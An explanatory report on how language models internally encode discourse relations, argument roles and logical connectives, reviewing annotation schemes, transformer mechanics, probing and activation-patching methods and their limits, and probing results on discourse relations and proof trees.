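# How language models internally represent argument structure and logical connectives

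## Arguments, connectives and the parts of a language model

Language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The text they learn from contains many words that show how one statement relates to another ("because", "so", "but") or determine what a compound statement claims ("not", "or", "if"). Models use these words fluently. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, try to find out how models encode these words and whether the argument a model writes is related to how it reached its answer.

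### Spans, relations and connectives

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, build their experiments on pairs of sentences like these:

- Bob is hungry, so he goes to the canteen.
- Bob is hungry, but the canteen is closed.

The two sentences begin the same way. After "so", a reader expects a consequence of Bob's hunger, and after "but", something surprising given that hunger. Swapping the endings makes both sentences sound wrong.

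The sentences "Bob is hungry, so he goes to the canteen" and "Bob is hungry, but the canteen is closed" each join two stretches of text, or *spans*. A *discourse relation* is the connection in meaning between two spans. The relation in the first sentence is result. The relation in the second is concession, a kind of contrast in which one span contradicts an expectation that the other raises. A *discourse connective* is a word or phrase that signals such a relation, here "so" or "but".

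Relations also occur without connectives. Lascarides and Asher, in *Segmented Discourse Representation Theory*, compare "Max fell. John helped him up" with "Max fell. John pushed him." Readers infer that the help came after the fall and that the push came before it and caused it, although no word states the order or the cause.

In this report, an argument is a set of reasons offered for a conclusion. Linguists also use "argument structure" in a different sense, for a verb and its participants. In "Mary gave John a book", for example, the arguments of "gave" are Mary, John and the book.

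### Three annotation schemes

To test whether a model encodes discourse relations, researchers need texts in which people have labelled those relations. Most of the labels come from three schemes that define a relation differently.

The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) covers about a million words of *Wall Street Journal* articles. In *Reflections on the Penn Discourse TreeBank, Comparable Corpora, and Complementary Annotation*, its makers Prasad, Webber and Joshi (2014) say that a relation holds between exactly two spans, Arg1 and Arg2. Annotators looked first for explicit connectives. Where none linked two neighbouring sentences in a paragraph, they inserted one that would fit, such as "as a result", and named the implicit relation. The second version of the corpus contains almost as many implicit relations (16,224) as explicit ones (18,459). *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0* (Prasad,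 Webber and colleagues, 2019) added about 13,000 annotations.

PDTB labels run from the general to the specific. In one record from the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Sample annotation of explicit relations*, small businesses call cheaper health insurance a dream come true, "but then they wake up to a nightmare". The label is Comparison.Concession.Arg2-as-denier, which means the second span denies what the first led the reader to expect.

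The corpus also shows that a word does not always signal the same relation. Prasad and colleagues report that "since" on its own has a temporal sense in only 51% of cases, while "ever since" always has one. "So" can signal a result, but it also strengthens an adjective ("so short") and forms part of "do so". A model's response to the word "so" is therefore not enough to show that the model represents the result relation.

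Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) dates from about 1983, when Bill Mann, Sandy Thompson and Christian Matthiessen were working on computer programs that write text and found no theory of discourse detailed enough to guide one. In most RST relations one span, the *nucleus*, matters more to the text than the other, the *satellite*. The RST site's *Introduction to RST* uses a claim followed by evidence as its model case, with the claim as the nucleus and the evidence as the satellite. An analyst who applies the label Evidence judges that the author thought readers might doubt the claim, would accept the evidence, and would then believe the claim more strongly. The site analyses a magazine abstract, "Darwin as a Geologist", in which the statement that Darwin's main work on the *Beagle* was geology supports the idea that he worked as a geologist. Readers understand this support even though the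 abstract contains no word for "evidence".

RST relations also nest. Two related spans form a larger span, which is then related to another span, and so on until a single tree covers the text. *Annotation Guidelines for Rhetorical Structure* puts the number of relation types at about 25. The PDTB assumes no structure above the single relation, so a chain of reasoning with an intermediate conclusion is annotated as separate pairs of spans.

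Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides's Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT) treats the relations between spans of text as part of what the text claims about the world, and gives them truth conditions. For a large group of relations, a relation R holds between spans A and B when both spans are true and a further condition specific to R is met. For Explanation, the condition is that the event in B caused the event in A. "Max fell. John pushed him" is therefore false if Max slipped before John's push landed, even though both sentences are true. Lascarides and Asher call such relations veridical, and Contrast is among them. Alternation, their rendering of "or", is not veridical, since "Bob is at home or at work" commits the speaker to neither half. SDRT also allows two relations between the same spans. In "John bought an apartment but he rented it", the second span both contrasts with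 the first and describes what happened next.

Comparing results across the schemes requires translating between their labels. The selection below is from the mapping Miao and Kan made for their own experiments, and it shows the connective they assign to each PDTB label.

| PDTB label | Connective | RST labels | SDRT labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency.Cause.Reason | because | cause, evidence, justify, motivation, comment | Explanation |
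| Contingency.Cause.Result | so | result | Result |
| Comparison.Contrast | by comparison | contrast, antithesis | Contrast |
| Comparison.Concession.Arg2-as-denier | however | concession | Correction |
| Expansion.Conjunction | and | list, background, other | Continuation, Parallel, Comment |

Some of these matches are rough. In an RST concession the writer affirms both spans, whereas an SDRT Correction entails that the first span is false. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that even the relation behind "if" has different names in different schemes, and they sort all the labels in their data into 17 classes. In *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*, Braud, Zeldes and colleagues (2025) drew up a similar set of 17 for a competition covering 39 datasets in 16 languages. The best entry chose the right class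 for 71% of the span pairs on average, so scores well below 100% are normal on this kind of data, even for a system built for the task.

### Premises, conclusions and validity

An *argument* consists of one or more *premises* offered in support of a *conclusion*. Discourse relations and arguments overlap without coinciding, and "because" shows where they part:

- Bob is hungry because he skipped lunch.
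- Bob must be hungry, because he is queuing at the canteen.

The first sentence presupposes that Bob is hungry and gives the cause. In the second, the queue is a reason to believe that Bob is hungry, so it is a premise rather than a cause. RST has separate labels for cause and evidence, and the third version of the PDTB labels the evidential use Cause+Belief. The mapping above puts both uses under Reason. If a model's activations distinguish "Reason" from "Result" in data labelled that way, the finding applies to a mixture of causes and premises and does not show whether the model separates the two.

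An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "Bob is hungry, so he goes to the canteen" is not valid, since Bob could be hungry and stay at his desk. Adding the premise "if Bob is hungry, he goes to the canteen" makes it valid. Validity does not depend on whether the premises are true, so "All fish can fly; salmon are fish; therefore salmon can fly" is valid even though its conclusion is false. *Plausibility* is a separate property: whether a statement is true in the real world, regardless of the argument for it. A model could easily rely on one property when the task calls for the other.

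### Logical connectives and everyday words

A *logical connective* is a word that fixes the truth of a compound statement from the truth of its parts alone. Four of them matter here. With T for true and F for false, their truth tables are:

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | F | T | T | T |
| T | F | F | F | T | F |
| F | T | T | F | T | T |
| F | F | T | F | F | T |

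The table is enough to check simple arguments. Let A be "Bob is hungry" and B be "Bob goes to the canteen". The premises "if A then B" and "A" are both true only in the first row, and B is true there, so the inference to B is valid. Now take "if A then B" and "B" as premises. Both are true in the first row and also in the third, where A is false. For example, Bob may have gone to the canteen to meet a friend. So the inference from B to A is invalid, although it uses the same words in much the same arrangement.

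Everyday usage differs from the truth table in several places. The table's "or" is inclusive, so "A or B" is true when both parts are true, but "soup or salad" on a menu normally means one and not both (the exclusive "or"). The table also makes "if A then B" true whenever A is false, so "if Bob is a teapot, the canteen is closed" counts as true. Most speakers would reject that sentence because they expect "if" to mark some dependence between the parts.

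"But" has the same truth table as "and". "Bob is hungry but the canteen is closed" is true exactly when both clauses are true. "But" also signals contrast, which can change how a reader understands the words around it. In an example from Lascarides and Asher, a judge asks where the defendant is, the barrister answers that he is in the pub drinking, and the next sentence reads "The bailiff found him slumped beneath the bar." Readers take "the bar" to be the one in the pub, unless the sentence begins with "But", in which case they take it to be the one in the courtroom. Lascarides and Asher attribute the effect to linguistic convention, since knowledge of pubs and courts is the same in both versions.

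"Because" has no truth table, since the truth of the two statements it joins does not determine the truth of the whole sentence. Suppose that Max fell, that John pushed him, and that it was a Tuesday. "Max fell because John pushed him" may be true while "Max fell because it was a Tuesday" is false, even though both sentences join two true statements.

Some words are both logical and discourse connectives. The PDTB's list of discourse connectives includes "and", "or" and "if" as well as "because", "so" and "but". "Not" is only a logical connective, since it applies to a single statement and doesn't join two spans. It matters whether an experiment on "or" tested its truth table or the relation between two spans, because a model could get one right and the other wrong.

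### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a fixed series of steps. GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model that Miao and Kan use, is a convenient example. Larger models have the same basic design.

The text first becomes a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector for each token, in this case a list of 1,024 numbers. The vector that the model holds at a given position and stage of processing is an *activation*. It then passes through 24 *layers*. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the running activation x at every position:

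x ← x + (output of the attention heads)

x ← x + (output of the MLP block)

Because layers add to the activation and do not overwrite it, information from an early layer can remain available to a late one.

An *attention head* copies information from earlier positions to the current one. At position i the head computes a query vector q, and at each position j up to and including i it computes a key vector k and a value vector v. The match between query and key determines how much weight the head gives to position j:

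weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, and a further multiplication converts this sum into an update for x. GPT-2 medium has 16 heads in each layer. Researchers refer to them by layer and number, counting from zero, so "head 21.9" is head 9 of layer 21.

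The *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) transforms the activation at each position separately. It can combine information already at that position but cannot bring in any from elsewhere. Eichin and colleagues point out that attention is the only connection between a prediction and earlier positions. A model must therefore use attention heads at some stage to compute anything about the relation between two spans.

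After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a raw score, or *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Suppose a prompt offers the two endings from the canteen example and then stops at "Bob is hungry, so". The activation at "so" initially encodes little more than the word and its position. By the last layer, it should produce a higher logit for "he" than for "the", which requires information from the earlier words. If "but" replaces "so", the preference should reverse. Because no position can draw on later ones, the activations at "Bob is hungry" are identical in both prompts, and every difference arises at the connective or after it. This makes such pairs useful for tracing where in the model the connective has its effect.

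### From "A" to "therefore B"

A language model writes one token at a time, adding each token to its input before it computes the next. When it writes "A, therefore B", its attention heads can draw on the words of A as it produces B. The model may have computed B from A, as the sentence implies. Or B may already have been the likely conclusion before the model wrote A, because B is plausible or because the training text often pairs that answer with that question. In that case, the model then produced an A of the sort that people usually put before such a conclusion. A model trained on human writing learns to use "therefore" in both cases, so the word does not show which one occurred. To find out, researchers train small classifiers to read information from the model's activations, or alter the activations and observe how the output changes.

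## What probes and interventions can each establish

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, and an *intervention* is a deliberate change to those activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain certain information, and an intervention gives evidence about whether the model uses it.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether GPT-2 medium distinguishes the result relation from concession. They could take these steps:

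1. Collect 2,000 pairs of spans that annotators have labelled Result or Concession.
2. Run the model on each text and save the activation at one layer and position, such as layer 12 at the last token of the second span. Each text then yields a vector x of 1,024 numbers.
3. Use 1,600 of the texts to fit a vector of weights w and a number b, so that p(Result) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))) comes out high for Result and low for Concession.
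4. Score the fitted classifier on the 400 texts held out from the fitting.

The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. The probe is linear because it uses only the weighted sum w · x, which measures how far the activation x extends along the direction w. Researchers report the probe's accuracy or AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen Result text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Concession text, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

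If the probe reaches 95% accuracy, layer 12 contains information that separates the two labels, but later layers may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. Also, if most Result texts contain "so" and most Concession texts contain "but", the probe may only be detecting those two words.

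### Checks on probes

A probe is itself a trained model, and a powerful one can learn a task even when the activations barely help. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising which word has which label. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. It tests the method on part-of-speech tagging, using activations from ELMo, a language model older than the transformers discussed here.

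| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise almost anything. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer appears to hold the information. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

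A control task works best when it closely matches the shortcut a probe might take. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random labels treat "love" as always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is to memorise them and the task hardly resembles language. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to the data. Position in a chain of reasoning was the likely shortcut, so one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control. For discourse relations, a comparable control would hold the connective fixed.

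Another baseline is a model with the same architecture but random weights. Its activations still carry information about the input words, which a probe can use. If the probe does almost as well on this model as on the trained one, we can conclude little from its score about what the model learned in training.

Neither baseline removes correlations within the texts. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) probed for the grammatical gender of Spanish nouns and got above 90% accuracy on ordinary sentences. When they added copies of the sentences with only the gender changed, accuracy dropped to around 60%, close to chance. The probes had relied on other features that tend to correlate with gender.

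In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) give a more formal way to separate the probe's contribution from the language model's. They trained a transformer on short programs that move a robot around a grid and probed it for the robot's intermediate states, which did not appear in the training text. They then trained a second probe on states computed under different rules for the same commands. If the different rules are no harder to learn but the second probe does worse, the language model must account for some of the gap. This method is hard to apply to ordinary prose because nobody can write down the rules that generated it.

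### Erasing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from BERT's activations to test whether the model used it. BERT is a Google model trained to fill in missing words. They fitted a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random directions.

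| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction: unedited | Property erased | Random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet erasing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the damage from erasure, though six is a small sample.

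In these runs, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, erasing phrase boundaries lowered prediction accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the final layer. The method also removes only the information about a property that a linear probe can find, and Amini and colleagues point out that it may remove other properties along with the target. In the fine-grained part-of-speech experiment, deleting the same number of random directions was enough to lower accuracy by 38 points, which shows how blunt the method can be.

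### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the standard three runs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In the clean run, researchers save the model's activations as it processes a prompt. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar prompt that calls for a different answer. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again with one activation replaced by its saved value from the clean run.

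Take the two canteen prompts again, with the one that stops at "so" as the clean prompt and the one that stops at "but" as the corrupted prompt. The score is the logit difference (LD), here the logit for "he" minus the logit for "the". Recovery is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

The logits below are invented.

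| Run | "he" | "the" | LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ("so") | 14.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted ("but") | 11.5 | 13.5 | −2.0 |
| Corrupted, head A patched | 12.5 | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted, head B patched | 11.5 | 11.0 | 0.5 |

For head A, recovery is (0.5 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.5. Head B gets the same score, but patching it left the logit for "he" unchanged and only lowered the logit for "the". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch that just damages the model can produce this pattern, because the corrupted run starts out favouring the wrong answer. They advise also checking each logit separately.

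Patching the whole activation at the connective would give a recovery of exactly 1 at every layer, because the two prompts differ only there. Researchers learn more from smaller patches, such as one head's output. They also apply the formula to whole circuits by keeping the circuit's clean activations and corrupting everything outside it. Many papers call the resulting score "faithfulness", which is unrelated to whether a model's written reasoning is faithful.

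The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, and putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the original ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that reads from A and B. If C requires both inputs, restoring A alone does nothing, while corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If either input is enough, restoring A alone works, while corrupting A alone has no effect. Researchers who patch in only one direction could therefore miss A.

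Results also depend on how the corrupted prompt is made. Zhang and Nanda tried both swapping a key word and adding random noise to its vector. In GPT-2 XL, the middle layers looked two to five times as important for recalling facts with noise as with word swaps. They recommend swapping words, since noise can push the model into states that no real text produces.

### Related tools

Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts, and the drop in performance indicates how much the component contributed. It needs no second prompt, but Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching because ablation disrupts everything the component carries, not only the feature of interest.

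An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads from the patched one. Path patching sends the changed activation to a single later component and leaves the others with their original input, so it can show whether head A influences the answer directly or through head B.

Patching thousands of components one by one is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes as an activation a changes:

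effect of patching a ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂LD/∂a

This is a first-order approximation when the gradient is taken from the corrupted run. It assumes that the model's response changes linearly from the corrupted state, so it is inaccurate where the true response is nonlinear.

Two other tools read activations without changing them. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion step to an activation from an earlier layer, to show which words the model would predict if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers interpret a direction by looking at the texts that activate it, and they can then patch or ablate it to test the interpretation.

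A steering vector v is a direction that researchers add to an activation x, scaled by a chosen strength α: x ← x + αv. They often obtain v by subtracting the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another. If adding v makes a model call more arguments valid, for example, the vector controls that judgement, though the model may usually reach it another way.

### What interventions can miss

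Patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a prompt about which country each one leads. This finds components that distinguish the two people but misses any that represent "political leader" or "the answer is a country". Patching between "so" and "but" would likewise miss a component that responds to all connectives in the same way.

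Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how some attention heads become more important after researchers remove others. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found this compensation in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent backups were active all along. They propose that some components constantly oppose the signal from an earlier one, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. They gradually varied the signal's strength in four models that were judging statements true or false. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to it, and 52 of those opposed it. A backup that switched on only after damage would have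 shown no change at first and then a sudden response.

Changing one component at a time can hide effects that depend on two. When researchers patch head A, a later head B adjusts to the change, so they never see A changed while B stays as it was. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examined 185 runs on three models. In 171 of them, patching two sites together made the interaction they were looking for more than ten times as visible, in mean square, as patching each site alone. In practice, patching one site at a time may sometimes miss little. In a well-known GPT-2 small circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", they found that changing an earlier head altered the effect of a later one by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size, a result they treat as exploratory.

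A circuit that perfectly recovers a network's behaviour may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions such as exclusive "or", keeping the networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, so a high recovery score shows that a circuit is sufficient, but not that it is the only one.

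Patching along a single direction can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how the direction may combine a part that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output with a part that affects the output but normally stays constant. Patching along the direction changes this second part, which alters the answer through a pathway the model was not using. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one such direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP block that contained it gave −8% on the same measure. Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching its whole component is therefore a useful check, though some researchers argue that effects of this kind can still be meaningful.

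Steering raises the same problem on a larger scale. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built steering vectors to put verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and to translate English into Spanish in a Llama model. The vectors achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of patching in the correct activations at all the remaining layers. But they were 77 and 26 times as large as the change the model itself makes at that layer when it does the task. When shrunk to that natural size, they lost nearly all their effect. Patching in the correct activation at that layer alone also had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering worked well, so their result does not show how often this happens.

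In a stricter test from the same paper, Shih and colleagues trained models to track a state that changes over a series of moves, then altered one hidden part of that state in the activations without changing the text. In two versions of the task, a Qwen model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. The result depended correctly on the next move, so the edit had changed a value that the model was computing with.

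### Readable but not causal

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed reading and steering over the course of training. The study used Pythia, a family of models with publicly available snapshots from different stages of training. It covered six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. At each point Xun measured three things on four families of controlled tasks:

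- how well a linear probe could read the target property from the activations (AUROC);
- how well the model's own answer scores separated the same labels (AUROC);
- how much the answer score changed when Xun added the probe's direction to the activation, compared with adding random directions of the same size.

Probes scored at least 0.98 on held-out data at every model size from step 1,000 onwards. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.52 at step 1,000 to 0.91 at the end of training.

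Steering along the probe's direction hardly worked at any stage of training. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, the effect was within two standard deviations of the effect of random directions. Four of the other five effects were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps, so steering towards the answer made it less likely. The only positive effect was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 would fall outside that range by chance alone.

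The study's subtitle, *Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal*, overstates these results, because the probe's direction never became reliably causal. Xun pre-registered two tests of whether the onset of control shifts with model size or training time, and both were inconclusive. A smaller replication on another model family, OLMo-2, gave weaker evidence for the same pattern. In the two largest Pythia models, the effects at the standard steering strength were smaller than the typical effect of a random direction, so the experiment could not have detected a weak influence there. Xun changed only one direction at one layer, so the models may still have used the property through other directions or at other layers.

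## Reading discourse relations and argument roles from activations

Probes can predict the discourse relation between two spans of text from a model's internal state much better than chance. It is harder to tell whether they detect the relation itself or a word or topic that often comes with it. Researchers have studied the roles of premise and conclusion far less than discourse relations.

### Early probes

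Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, tested seven models on seven tasks and probed each layer separately. For one task they removed the connective between two spans and trained a small MLP to choose the missing word from 15 options. In two others, the MLP had to name the RST relation between two spans, or decide whether the first, the second or both were nuclei. These are the results for BERT and GPT-2 small, which both have 12 layers:

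| Task | Share of commonest answer | BERT, layer 1 | BERT, best layer | GPT-2, layer 1 | GPT-2, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing connective | 21% | 28% | 59% | 47% | 52% |
| RST relation | 37% | 38% | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| Nucleus or satellite | 59% | 62% | 81% | 72% | 77% |

BERT's scores climb steeply through the middle layers, while GPT-2's rise only slightly. Part of the difference comes from the set-up. BERT's probe read a single marker token at the start of the text, which has collected little information by layer 1, whereas GPT-2's probe read the average activation of each span, which already reflects the span's words at that layer. GPT-2's later layers add only five points on the missing connective, so the words in the two spans probably account for most of its score.

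None of the models did well at putting shuffled sentences back in order, and the best rank correlation was about 0.4. Relations between neighbouring spans seem easier to read from activations than the structure of a longer passage.

Other researchers looked for that larger structure in attention weights. Koto and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhu and colleagues that used a parser to turn film reviews into RST trees, then probed attention for summary features of each tree. Koto's group objects that the parses may contain errors and that the features leave out which span is the nucleus. *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* (2023) extended the search to conversations.

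### Seventeen relations in thirteen languages

Eichin and colleagues tested much larger models on far more data: 224,281 relations in 13 languages, annotated under RST, the PDTB, SDRT or a dependency scheme. Their 17 merged classes extend an earlier mapping between RST and SDRT. Six of them matter most for everyday connectives:

| Merged class | Relations it includes | Typical connective |
|---|---|---|
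| Contingency | conditions, "unless" | if |
| Adversative | contrast, concession, exception | but |
| Structuring | lists, headings, disjunction | or |
| Topic-change | PDTB conjunction | and |
| Causal | one event leads to another | so, because |
| Explanation | a reason or justification | because |

The Structuring class includes lists and headings as well as "or", so a high score for it is poor evidence about how a model encodes "or". The Explanation class is the closest to the relation between a premise and its conclusion, because it covers justifications.

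Eichin and colleagues trained their probes on attention weights rather than activations. For each attention head, they recorded the largest weight within the first span, the largest within the second, and the largest from the second span back to the first. A probe with one hidden layer then predicted the class from these weights. For a model the size of GPT-2 medium, with 24 layers of 16 heads, this would give the probe 1,152 numbers per pair of spans.

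They applied this method to 23 models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model with half as many parameters as the largest ones tested, did best, averaging 58.2% across the datasets. For comparison, they trained DisCoDisCo, a classifier that won a 2021 competition on this task. A single version trained on all the data averaged 47.9%, and separate versions for each dataset averaged 65.7%.

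Probes were generally more accurate on larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy rose from 42.0% at the smallest size to 56.9% at the largest. The languages a model was trained on also seemed to matter. Probes on Phi-4, which supports only English, reached 51.6%, compared with 54.5% for a Qwen model of the same size. But BLOOM covers 46 languages, and no probe on a BLOOM model exceeded 43.8%.

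In Aya-23-35B, the accuracy of single-layer probes rose quickly and levelled off around layers 10 to 15 of 40. In later layers it fell by 5–10% for the Romance and Germanic languages, and by almost 50% for Turkish and Thai. Eichin and colleagues infer that the model represents discourse most similarly across languages in its middle layers. Accuracy for Adversative and Enablement (one span makes the other possible) peaked around layers 10 to 20, but it stayed low in all layers for Evaluation and for Explanation, the class nearest to a premise.

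A probe trained only on English scored 49% on Spanish, 48.2% on Portuguese and 45.3% on French. The French figure is close to the 50.7% from a probe trained on all 13 languages. Adding other languages to the training data usually raised scores, by 6.9 points for Turkish and about 2 points each for Farsi, Chinese and French. It did not help Basque, and it lowered the Thai score by 3.2 points. By contrast, the version of DisCoDisCo trained on everything did much worse than the separate versions.

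The probe's most common mistakes involved Elaboration, the most frequent class, which it often confused with Explanation and Framing. All three add information to what came before and differ mainly in the writer's purpose. The probe also labelled most Comparison pairs as Adversative. Eichin and colleagues attribute this to some of the datasets using one label for both similarities and differences.

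### Connective, topic or relation?

The clearest test of whether a probe only detects connectives is to score it separately on relations with and without a connective from the same dataset. Eichin and colleagues don't report separate scores, so the nearest comparison is between datasets. With Aya-23-35B, they got 83.4% on the Thai data, which contain only relations with a connective, and 68.8% on the English PDTB, which contains both kinds. DisCoDisCo trained on all the data also had its best score on Thai (90.6%, against 59.1% on the PDTB). The two datasets also differ in language and in their mix of relations, so the gap is only suggestive.

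It does fit other work. *HITS at DISRPT 2025* (Fan, Banerjee and Strube, 2025) gives missing connectives as one reason the task is hard even in a single language. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models answer questions about discourse better when the connective is present.

The Aya probe scored 58.2% using attention both between and inside the spans, 53.7% using only attention between them, and 45.5% using only attention inside each one. Much of the score therefore doesn't require measuring how one span attends to the other. A connective inside the second span could explain this, as could the spans' topic or length. The experiment can't separate these possibilities from a real representation of the relation, because activations in the second span may already carry information from the first.

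The probe might also detect which dataset a text comes from. PDTB data, for instance, have no Attribution relations, so a probe that detects the source can rule out some labels without information about how the spans relate.

Two results count against the simplest version of the rival explanation. BERT still reached 59% when Koto and colleagues removed the connective, and the English probe's success on French can't depend on English words because the probe receives only attention weights. However, the missing-connective task leaves topic words in place, and the probe could still depend on heads that respond to causal connectives in both languages. Neither study reports a baseline with random weights. Miao and Kan instead intervene on activations.

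### Proof trees in attention weights

Deduction puzzles offer a more controlled setting, because researchers know which statements support the answer. Take these four statements and the question whether Bob goes to the canteen:

- Bob is hungry.
- If someone is hungry, they go to the canteen.
- Anne is tall.
- If someone is tall, they play basketball.

Only the first two matter, and they form a small proof tree with the fact at the bottom (height 0) and the rule above it (height 1). *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) tried to recover such trees from attention. It tested LLaMA-7B on ProofWriter, a collection of puzzles like this one, and on school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC).

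For each statement they measured how strongly the question attended to it at each layer, averaged over the heads. A simple classifier, which labels an example by looking up the most similar known ones, then predicted which statements belonged to the tree and at what height. They compared its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight, with the F1 from a model with random weights:

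score = (F1_trained − F1_random) / (1 − F1_random)

A score of 0 means that the trained model's attention is no more informative than the random model's, and 1 means perfect recovery.

| Task | LLaMA's accuracy | Score: which statements | Score: height |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95% | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| ProofWriter, 8 statements | 92% | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86% | 0.09 | 0.80 |
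| ProofWriter, 24 statements, after fine-tuning | 100% | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| ARC, trees of depth 1 | 56% | 0.97 | 0.62 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that LLaMA often reasons through a tree step by step. But when the model is given 24 statements, its attention hardly shows which ones matter, even though the model answers 86% of the questions correctly, and all of them after fine-tuning. Averaging over attention heads may hide the few that select the right statements, or the model may select them in some other way.

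The height scores look stronger, but they may only reflect the difference between facts and rules. The ProofWriter trees had a depth of at most 1, so the two heights probably correspond to these two kinds of statement. A classifier could separate them by words such as "if", which appear in rules, and score well without detecting any order of reasoning. The random-weights baseline only partly excludes this explanation, since training may change how a model attends to "if".

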